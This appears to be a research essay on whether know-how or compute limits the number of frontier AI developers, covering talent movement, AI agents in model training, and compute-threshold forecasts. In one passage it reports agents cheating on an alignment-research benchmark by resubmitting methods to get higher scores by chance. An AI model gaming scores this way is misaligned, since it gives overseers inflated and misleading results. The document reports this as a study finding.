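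The funding rounds also gave investors who might have financed a spinout reasons not to. According to 冯, Liang asked investors not to recruit his staff, and many of China's leading investment firms now own part of DeepSeek and would lose money if its team broke up. Until recently, hardly anyone had left DeepSeek to found a company. Tech星球 reported the first case involving a core member in late November 2026.

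Non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a rival for some time after leaving, often don't stop researchers from changing labs. California, where many of the leading American labs are, does not enforce them. Chinese law allows them for up to two years for senior and technical staff if the employer pays compensation, but the moves from ByteDance to Tencent suggest that Chinese companies often don't enforce them, or that the new employer covers the cost.

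Trade-secret law applies in both countries, but it protects explicit knowledge much better than tacit knowledge, because a court can order an engineer to return files but can hardly order them to forget how to recognise a failing training run. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI, and it sued OpenAI the next month. Such lawsuits may slow the spread of data recipes and code while leaving engineers free to use their judgement, which is the hardest thing for another team to get without hiring them.

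A damaged reputation doesn't necessarily stop a skilled researcher either. ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for sabotaging its training jobs and sought 8 million yuan in damages. 万 reports that he later founded a company that investors valued at $200 million.

The Chinese state can restrict researchers' movement in ways that companies can't. In early 2025, American news organisations reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These limits don't stop a researcher from moving from DeepSeek to Xiaomi, so they hardly affect how many capable teams China can have. They matter more to a company in Brazil, for example, which would have to recruit experienced researchers from abroad.

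## Can AI agents supply the missing know-how?

Besides hiring, the food-delivery firm could get know-how from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. Their training data presumably includes many of the published recipes for training models. An agent can write training code, look for faults in a cluster, search the literature and run experiments overnight. If it does these things well enough, a team with two or three experts could do work that used to take twenty.

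Model training suits agents because nearly all of the work happens on computers. In a biology laboratory, a model can tell a novice what to do, but the novice still has to do it by hand. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Those models are now more than a year old, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. The result fits the history of biological weapons programmes, where good information was often not enough. But it is weak evidence about model training, because an agent can do that work itself without having to teach a person the skill.

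### Writing and repairing software

Much of a training project is software engineering, and agents are now very good at some kinds of it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons why it was wrong. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner writes that the team would never have attempted the rewrite by hand, because it would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features in the meantime. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since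 June, and that hardly anyone noticed the change.

Rewriting a program is easier to check than training a model, because a training team has no test suite that shows whether a half-finished model is as good as it should be. Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks, so Sumner could see when the new version behaved like the old one. Sumner had also created Bun, spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code, and stepped in when the copies started to undo each other's work. Even so, 19 known faults got through. One was a temporary value that Claude had left in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. That fault only mattered in large projects, much as some of Hugging Face's bugs only mattered in a full training run.

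Agents also seem to help with faults in research clusters. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff describe them as excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is mostly anecdotal, and OpenAI sells the agents, but it concerns the kind of local, practical knowledge that newcomers lack.

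OpenAI's agents work alongside people who already know how to train frontier models. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A first-time team could use the same agents but might not know when to intervene.

### Training small models

The most direct evidence comes from giving agents chips and asking them to train a model. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six tasks, with time limits of 4 to 12 hours and up to 16 chips. The agents started from very basic code and had no internet access. The paper compared their results with those of well-known human-built systems on the same hardware.

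| Task | Human-built system | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Best result from an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a model from scratch (prediction error, lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.33 | 13.60 |
| Choose data for further training (accuracy after a fixed final stage) | 17.5% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 15.5% |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning (tasks solved) | 53.9% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 44.2% |
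| Build software to run a large model (simulated income per chip-hour) | $8.18 | $11.52 | $9.70 | $0.75 |
| Build the software around a coding agent (score) | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.309 | 0.421 |
| Share 16 chips among 28 models (score) | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.392 | 0.469 |

Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system on five of six tasks and almost matched it on the sixth, for $425 in model fees. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could tailor their work to the time limit and the hardware, while the human-built systems mostly followed general published recipes. Experts with the same 12 hours might have done better than either.

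The task of choosing data is the one most like the data-mixture problem that took Hugging Face's engineers so much trial and error. Agents, like people, vary in their skill at it. The agents had about 700 billion tokens of public text to choose from and couldn't see the benchmarks. Opus 5.5 took 97% of its tokens from examples of step-by-step reasoning and scored nearly twice as high as the human recipe. Five of the eight agents that used open-weight models did worse than a mixture with equal shares of every dataset, and four of them would have done better to skip this stage.

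All of this happened at a very small scale. The three best pretrained models had at most 1.44 billion parameters and were trained on at most 21.6 billion tokens, so each took less than 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a fifty-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No agent had to keep thousands of chips working together, or decide whether to abandon a run that had already taken a month.

Other tests cover post-training. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has one chip, ten hours and no starter code to improve a small base model on a particular benchmark. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 4.5 to 36.5, compared with 44.8 for Alibaba's own post-trained version. The choice of agent mattered here too. *AutoTrainess* (2026) calls a smaller open-weight agent model's performance "subpar".

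In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further. They gave four Opus 5.5 agents eight chips each and 104 hours to turn the same base model into a good all-round assistant. The agents could use public data but couldn't call a stronger model, and nobody gave them research advice. On tests the agents had never seen, their model scored 48.2, against 9.2 for the base model and 47.9 for one of Alibaba's post-trained versions. But Alibaba's best reasoning version scored 63.0.

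According to the project's record, agents did some of the diagnostic work of an experienced engineer. One agent noticed that its model kept falling into repetitive loops during evaluation, and that reinforcement learning wasn't fixing them. It worked out that this was because the evaluation took the model's most likely next word every time on five of the six tasks, while training used randomly sampled answers, which rarely looped. The agent changed a quarter of the training attempts to match the evaluation and rebuilt its set of problems, and the next version scored 57.3, up from 49.7.

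The agents also had weaknesses. All four built on the same public dataset within the first hour and tried few alternatives afterward. They checked the format and difficulty of their data but rarely whether the answers were correct. The system around them also helped a lot by supplying starter code, running the jobs and scoring the models. A newcomer would have to build something similar before its agents could work this smoothly, although agents could presumably help build it.

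Nearly everything in the winning recipe was a known method. This lack of novelty matters less for a follower than for a leader, because a team trying to stay within a year of the frontier mostly needs to choose among published methods and make them work together.

### Finding better methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) directly compared AI agents with experienced researchers. The researchers who ran the study chose ten faults in the behaviour of small open models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and reading each other's results. Each test allowed about half an hour of training on one chip.

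The study also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of about six hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150.

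Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and passed a check for damage to its general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The study shows that agents can find good methods when each attempt takes little compute and a benchmark measures success, but not that they have better ideas than people.

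Another experiment used a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on an automated test of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This experiment is the closest of these studies to frontier training, but it covers only one late stage, and Anthropic had already built the model and the tools.

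A company with few experts would also have to notice when its agents cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. An inexperienced manager could easily mistake that for progress.

### Choosing what to try

Agents look much weaker at judging untested ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' views. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%. Almost all the models scored within the range that random guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models at general agent tasks.

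With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. It suggests that none of them matches the researchers. But the researchers often disagreed with each other. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%, barely above chance. The 77% figure applies to pairs chosen because the researchers felt confident and saw a large difference. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

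Other tests had similar results. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025. Experts compared some of them with papers from 2026, without knowing which were which, and thought the proposals were especially weak in their chances of success. *rTaste* (2026) found that agents could suggest useful small experiments but were worse at choosing among them. A team of agents did not make measurably better suggestions than a single agent using the same model, so a company can't easily get better judgement by running more copies.

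None of these tests measures how well agents choose which training experiment should get the chips, so they are only indirect evidence about the judgement a frontier team needs. But they help explain why agents succeeded elsewhere. In the study of ten faults, agents could make up for poor judgement by testing about 150 methods, because this took only about 75 chip-hours of training per fault. A follower with a year to catch up can't run 150 large experiments one after another, however many chips it has. Agents can therefore replace a lot of skilled work in small experiments, but people still have to judge which results will hold at full size.

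### Whether agents help newcomers or leaders more

On an optimistic reading, agents let newcomers rent much of the field's know-how. The food-delivery firm can use the same Opus 5.5 that ran the Athanor project, in as many copies as it can afford, without hiring anyone away from a rival. Agents also help weak teams more in one respect, because they prevent mistakes that an experienced lab already knows how to avoid. In Cottier's formula, a moderately experienced team pays about four times as much for compute as a top lab because it is less skilled. If agents removed that penalty, the team's compute bill would fall to about a quarter, while the top lab's would stay the same.

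Agents may instead help leading labs most, because those labs have better agents and more compute to run them. Sumner, for example, had access to Claude Fable 5 before its release. Epoch AI argues that labs with more compute can run more of the best models on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stays the same. In April 2026 it thought the gains so far were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected them to grow within a few years.

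By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A day of agent work isn't necessarily worth a day of human work, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much faster its research has become. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The price of AI agents alone shouldn't exclude a rich newcomer. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A newcomer with 50 researchers could match that for about $7.5 million a year, which is small compared with a few billion dollars of chips. Matching the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers, who used more than $7,000 a day each, would cost the same team about $90 million a year.

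Access to agents as useful as those at the leading labs is harder to buy. The labs' agents may be months ahead of the public ones, and they can draw on internal code and years of records of what the lab has tried. A newcomer's agents have only the public literature and whatever the newcomer has recorded itself. If a newcomer lost access to the best public models, it would have to use open-weight ones, which were much less reliable in *Singularity-Bench*. On average, agents using proprietary models roughly matched the human-built systems, while those using open-weight models scored about half as well. All eight failed submissions came from open-weight models.

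Both readings can be right, because agents can make a given level easier to reach while the leaders move further ahead. If private agents double a leader's rate of progress and public agents multiply a follower's by 1.5, a follower that starts six months behind will be a year behind after three years. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows that a newcomer needs agents nearly as useful as the leader's to remain frontier-capable.

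### What cheap expertise would do to the value of compute

The Athanor project cost about $11,800. The agents' own work cost only $1,074, and almost all the rest went to renting chips for training and testing. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish, while the chips sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time, so more agents would have achieved little without more chips. The team's best score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more.

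Whitfill and Wu's formula generalises this. If labour and compute have equal weights, increasing either tenfold has the same effect on research effort. If they are also hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5), ten times as much labour raises effort only 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour could at most double it. The tenfold increase in labour also makes an extra chip 3.3 times as valuable. OpenAI likewise expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

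Agents may also save some compute by finding more efficient methods. In *Singularity-Bench*, the three best pretrained models were smaller than the human-designed one and used fewer tokens. But richer labs can use the same improvements, so the gap in compute would remain.

Cheap expertise would therefore help most where chips are plentiful and experts are scarce, as at the food-delivery firm.

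## What the answer does to forecasts of who could release a frontier model

Some forecasts project how many AI models will exceed a given amount of training compute. They seem relevant to a government that wants to know how many organisations could publish a dangerous model in 2028, but they don't project how many teams will train those models or account for know-how.

### What the main forecasts count

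Forecasters count models above compute thresholds because regulators use such thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The AI Diffusion Framework, a rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects the number above 10²⁶ up to the start of 2030. The table gives running totals, with Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals and Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios in brackets.

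| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10²⁶ (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | About 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | About 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61–528) |

Kumar and Manning start with the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. A program then draws models at random from each size range until the compute runs out.

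Epoch AI instead starts with the largest training run. It multiplies expected hardware spending by the computing speed a dollar buys and by the length of the run, which gives growth in compute of about 4.6-fold a year. It then assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year and that their sizes relative to the largest follow the historical pattern.

The two forecasts roughly agree about the end of 2026, but this is weak confirmation because both extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database. Epoch AI's figure is also much higher by the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning also checked that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had used data from those years to build it.

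### How the forecasts compare with actual counts

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, so 33 was almost exactly in line with that forecast. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly fewer than both forecasts predicted.

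These counts are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5, this method gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate about 60 times as high, which is far above it.

The evidence for 2026 is even patchier, because labs usually keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

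On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some considerably less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The models below 10²⁶ included some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Still, forecasters would have expected Anthropic to supply many of the models above 10²⁶. If it supplied only a few, the median forecasts of 24 and 30 such models for the end of 2026 are probably too high, unless other labs made up the difference.

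### From models to developers

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers. OpenAI had trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. A forecast of 165 models therefore suggests far fewer than 165 organisations.

Epoch AI says future work should forecast the number of developers. Kumar and Manning come closest to including it, through what they call the largest model share, which is the fraction of a year's training compute for released models that goes into the biggest one. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can train a model that large, and if it is 5%, up to 20 can. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the frontier, so they gave more weight to low shares. They therefore assumed the number of developers, based on how compute is divided. In their model, anyone with enough compute can train a frontier model.

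Epoch AI's list averages 2.75 models per developer, which gives a crude way to convert model counts into developer counts. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP implies about 28 developers at the end of 2026 and 60 at the end of 2028. The 2028 figure is probably too high, because the model totals are cumulative and include every new release from the same developer.

A fixed threshold also falls further behind the frontier every year. Kumar and Manning therefore made a second forecast, counting only new models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. The median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the interval for 2028 is 7 to 35. If each developer releases two or three such models a year, there are five to eight developers.

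Counts based on compute can therefore range from five developers to 60, depending on the threshold. The moving threshold is closer to the definition of a frontier-capable team, but it is too strict. A skilled follower may need only about a ninth of the leader's compute to match it a year later.

### The forecast that allowed for talent

Ben Cottier, who studied the attempts to copy GPT-3, made the one early forecast that included know-how. In 2022 he estimated how many more organisations would build a GPT-3-class model by August 2024. The Chinchilla paper had just shown how to train such a model with about a third of the compute. Because a few organisations have far more money than the rest, he guessed that a threefold fall in cost would let ten times as many afford the model. About ten had already built one, so he expected about 100 more if talent was no obstacle. He then cut the figure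 to 20 to allow for talent, using intuition rather than his formula.

Epoch AI's data cover roughly the right models, because its category of large-scale models starts at 10²³ FLOP and Cottier had calculated that a GPT-3 equivalent would need 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP with the new method. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 such models by the end of March 2024. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), updated that October, counts 127 with known compute and 94 more that probably qualify. About 90% of them were language models.

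Both tallies count models rather than developers, so testing Cottier's forecast also requires an estimate of how many models each developer had trained. The table uses three values for this estimate. For each, it divides the 114 language models of known compute, or 198 including the probable ones, by the number of models per developer, then subtracts the ten developers that Cottier already knew about.

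| Models per developer | New developers, known compute only | New developers, including probable models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 89 |
| 2.75 | 31 | 62 |
| 4 | 19 | 40 |

The forecast that allowed for talent is closer in four of the six cases, but it is probably too low. The right number of models per developer is hard to judge. Meta had released a dozen downloadable models of this size by March 2024, which is a reason to use a higher number, but many small developers with one model each would lower the average. The tally also runs two months past Cottier's deadline, which slightly inflates all six figures.

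Even a true figure close to 20 would be only weak evidence that talent was the obstacle. By March 2024, anyone could download 38 of the 81 models Rahman and colleagues found. A company that needed a GPT-3-class model could adapt one of those for a small fraction of the cost of training its own, so many companies that could have built one had no reason to. If the true figure was 40 or 60, teams acquired the know-how faster than Cottier expected.

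### A model with two counts

A very simple model shows why it matters which input is scarce. Suppose that a frontier-capable developer needs an organisation that can pay and wants to, and a team that knows how to do the work. Suppose also that money can hire any willing team. Then:

Capable developers = the smaller of (organisations that will pay) and (teams that know how)

The figures below are illustrative. The 30 is close to the 28 developers implied by Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026, and the 15 is half of 30. Cheaper compute is assumed to bring in ten more organisations.

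| Situation | Will pay | Know how | Capable developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how is scarce | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| The same, with cheaper compute | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| The same, with one spinout | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Money is scarce | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with cheaper compute | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| The same, with one spinout | 15 | 31 | 15 |

Both situations start with 15 capable developers, so counting today's developers can't show which one the world is in. Cheaper compute adds ten developers if compute is scarce, but none if know-how is. A spinout adds a developer only if know-how is scarce and the lab it came from remains capable. Google and DeepSeek have both lost well-known researchers and remained capable.

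The result is an upper bound because it assumes that money can hire any team. At the other extreme, nobody can change employers. If 30 of 60 large organisations will pay, 15 have the know-how, and the two groups overlap only by chance, then on average 7.5 organisations meet both conditions. Ten more willing payers raise that to 10, while one more skilled team raises it only to 8. So when people can't move to where the money is, cheaper compute still increases the number of organisations that could release a frontier model, even though know-how is the scarcer input. The real market is somewhere between these two extremes.

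If most rich newcomers can develop know-how as quickly as DeepSeek did, the number of skilled teams will follow the number of organizations willing to pay, after a delay, and a shortage of know-how will be temporary.

Money limits followers less than one might guess from the count of 30. According to Epoch AI, an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and training runs use 20% to 60% of a chip's capacity. At 40%, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or about 2,900 chips for 100 days. At $2 a chip-hour, the run costs about $14 million. If experiments and failed runs bring the total to ten times that, the project costs about $140 million.

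Far more than 30 companies could afford to spend $140 million, and so could many governments. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, uses a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as its benchmark for a national model. So, at least for runs of this size, the number of organisations that will pay depends more on how many see a reason to than on how many can afford it.

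### How the counts could change by the end of 2028

A follower that keeps pace with the growth in frontier training compute will pay about $2 billion in two years, up from $140 million. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but it projects that the computing speed a dollar buys will improve only about 1.3-fold a year. At those rates, the follower's bill nearly quadruples each year.

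Followers may not have to increase their training compute as fast as past trends suggest. The compute for DeepSeek's largest run grew only about 2.2-fold a year between V3 and V4-Pro, and the lab stayed within a year of the leader. At that rate, the cost of following would be about $400 million after two years. McCandlish likewise said that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only more compute. If that is also true of the rest of the field, the cost of following could rise more slowly than past compute trends suggest.

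The number of teams that can train a frontier model depends on the supply of chips as well as their price. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the compute used in a frontier run grows fivefold a year and world capacity grows 3.3-fold, the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's chips can support falls by about a third each year.

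Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% at the end of 2025. Most newcomers would have to rent compute from one of these five companies, several of which train frontier models themselves.

Spinouts can add teams with the know-how to train frontier models, although most recent founders in China have chosen other kinds of work. Written recipes can bring teams that are now two years behind to within one year of the frontier, and AI agents could do the same for companies with few experts. Teams disappear when their members scatter or when their company gives up training very large models, as 01.AI did.

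The table combines these changes over the two years from the end of 2026. The yearly figures are guesses, except for the fall of a third in the low case.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that will pay, at the start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Yearly change | −34% | −10% | +20% |
| **Organisations that will pay, after two years** | 13 | 24 | 43 |
| Teams that know how, at the start | 15 | 15 | 15 |
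| Added each year by spinouts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Added each year by written recipes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Added each year by AI agents | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Lost each year | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Teams that know how, after two years** | 15 | 19 | 35 |
| **Capable developers, after two years** | 13 | 19 | 35 |

In the low case, money becomes the limit. Staying near the frontier now costs more than most budgets allow, and two skilled teams have nobody to pay for their training runs, so extra spinouts or better recipes would not increase the number of teams that could release a frontier model. The high case assumes that followers' costs rise slowly and that agents help newcomers nearly as much as they help the leaders. Know-how is still the limit in that case, because the number of funders willing to pay also grows.

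In the middle case, money becomes the limit after only five more teams. If agents added ten teams a year instead of one, there would be 37 skilled teams, but the number of capable developers would rise only from 19 to 24. Anyone who forecasts that agents will let almost anybody train a frontier model therefore also has to argue that many more organisations will want to pay for one.

All three cases fall well short of the 60 developers implied by Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2028. Much of the difference arises because their forecast includes any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, however outdated by then, while a frontier-capable team has to keep up as the frontier advances.

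### Where a count based on compute goes wrong

If know-how is the limit, a count based on compute includes organisations that could pay for a frontier model but couldn't train one. In the two-count model, that count is twice the correct number at the start and about a quarter too high after two years in the middle case.

A compute threshold can also leave out skilled teams. DeepSeek isn't among the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, because V3 took only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Even V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls just below the threshold, although it was only 3 to 8 months behind the frontier and anyone can download it. The Saudi oil company Aramco is on the list, with a model estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For somebody worried about open weights, DeepSeek is more important than Aramco.

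Because these errors concern different organisations, a forecast could get the total right and still direct attention to the wrong companies.

Lowering the threshold helps only partly. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. The lower threshold would still not cover V4-Pro. McCandlish also argued that regulators should consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of them.

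backslashN sees a wider problem in Anthropic's disclosure. Some proposals for international agreements rely on governments watching every large computing cluster. One of them, called Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods on the reasoning that only monitored clusters could make dangerous use of them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller clusters outside the monitoring could become dangerous sooner. The post's author hopes to have misunderstood. But the worry seems reasonable, since a team that learned Anthropic's methods from a publication could also skip much of the research compute that went into finding them.

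### A smaller and more connected releaser pool

A team that can train a frontier model may not want to publish its weights. Among the 16 largest models in Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*, which runs to early 2025, only Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2 had downloadable weights. Chinese labs have since published many more.

The size of the pool matters most for a model that nearly all developers would hold back. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of publishing such a model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

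1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of capable developers. It is 49% for the 13 developers in the low case, 62% for the 19 in the middle case and 83% for the 35 in the high case. The 5% is invented, but at any low rate a bigger pool makes a release noticeably more likely.

If know-how is the limit, though, the developers won't decide independently. Ten of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are American or Chinese, and the Chinese labs advertise most of their jobs in three cities. Some teams were also founded by people who left others, as Anthropic was by former OpenAI staff and Mistral partly was by former Meta staff. If the 19 developers in the middle case fell into five groups whose members always decided alike because they shared a government or investors, the chance of a release would fall from 62% to 23%. But when a group decided to publish, three or four developers would publish together.

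A pool like this is easier to monitor in some ways. A government could name most of the people who matter, and a policy agreed with a few labs would cover much of the pool. But the pool could grow without any visible purchase of chips. A few senior researchers who leave a lab and rent a cluster can become a new developer within about a year. By the formula, going from 15 developers to 16 raises the chance of a release only from 54% to 56%. The actual increase could be much larger, because researchers sometimes leave closed labs to publish.

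If compute is the limit, staff departures matter less. The pool of developers then grows when chips get cheaper or an investor decides to pay for another lab, and forecasters can get some warning from records of chip sales and cloud contracts. The new developers could be almost anywhere that has money and electricity.

The headhunter Allen estimated that about ten Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pretraining, or "about a dozen" in ChinaTechNews' English version. His estimate allows a rough check on the illustrative figures. If there are 30 willing payers in the world, a dozen in China leaves 18 elsewhere, which is plausible.

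The figure of 15 skilled teams is harder to reconcile with Allen's dozen in China. If all twelve were among the 15, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would fill the other three places, leaving none for Amazon, which is also within a year of the leader. Either there are more than 15 skilled teams, or some of Allen's dozen can pay for large runs without producing a model close to the frontier.

Allen was describing who can keep spending, so his estimate is better evidence about funding than about know-how. He also told Tech星球 that fewer Chinese teams were still doing their own pretraining. This is one recruiter's impression, but it suggests that fewer organizations in China are willing to pay for pretraining, as in the low and middle cases, even as the know-how spreads.
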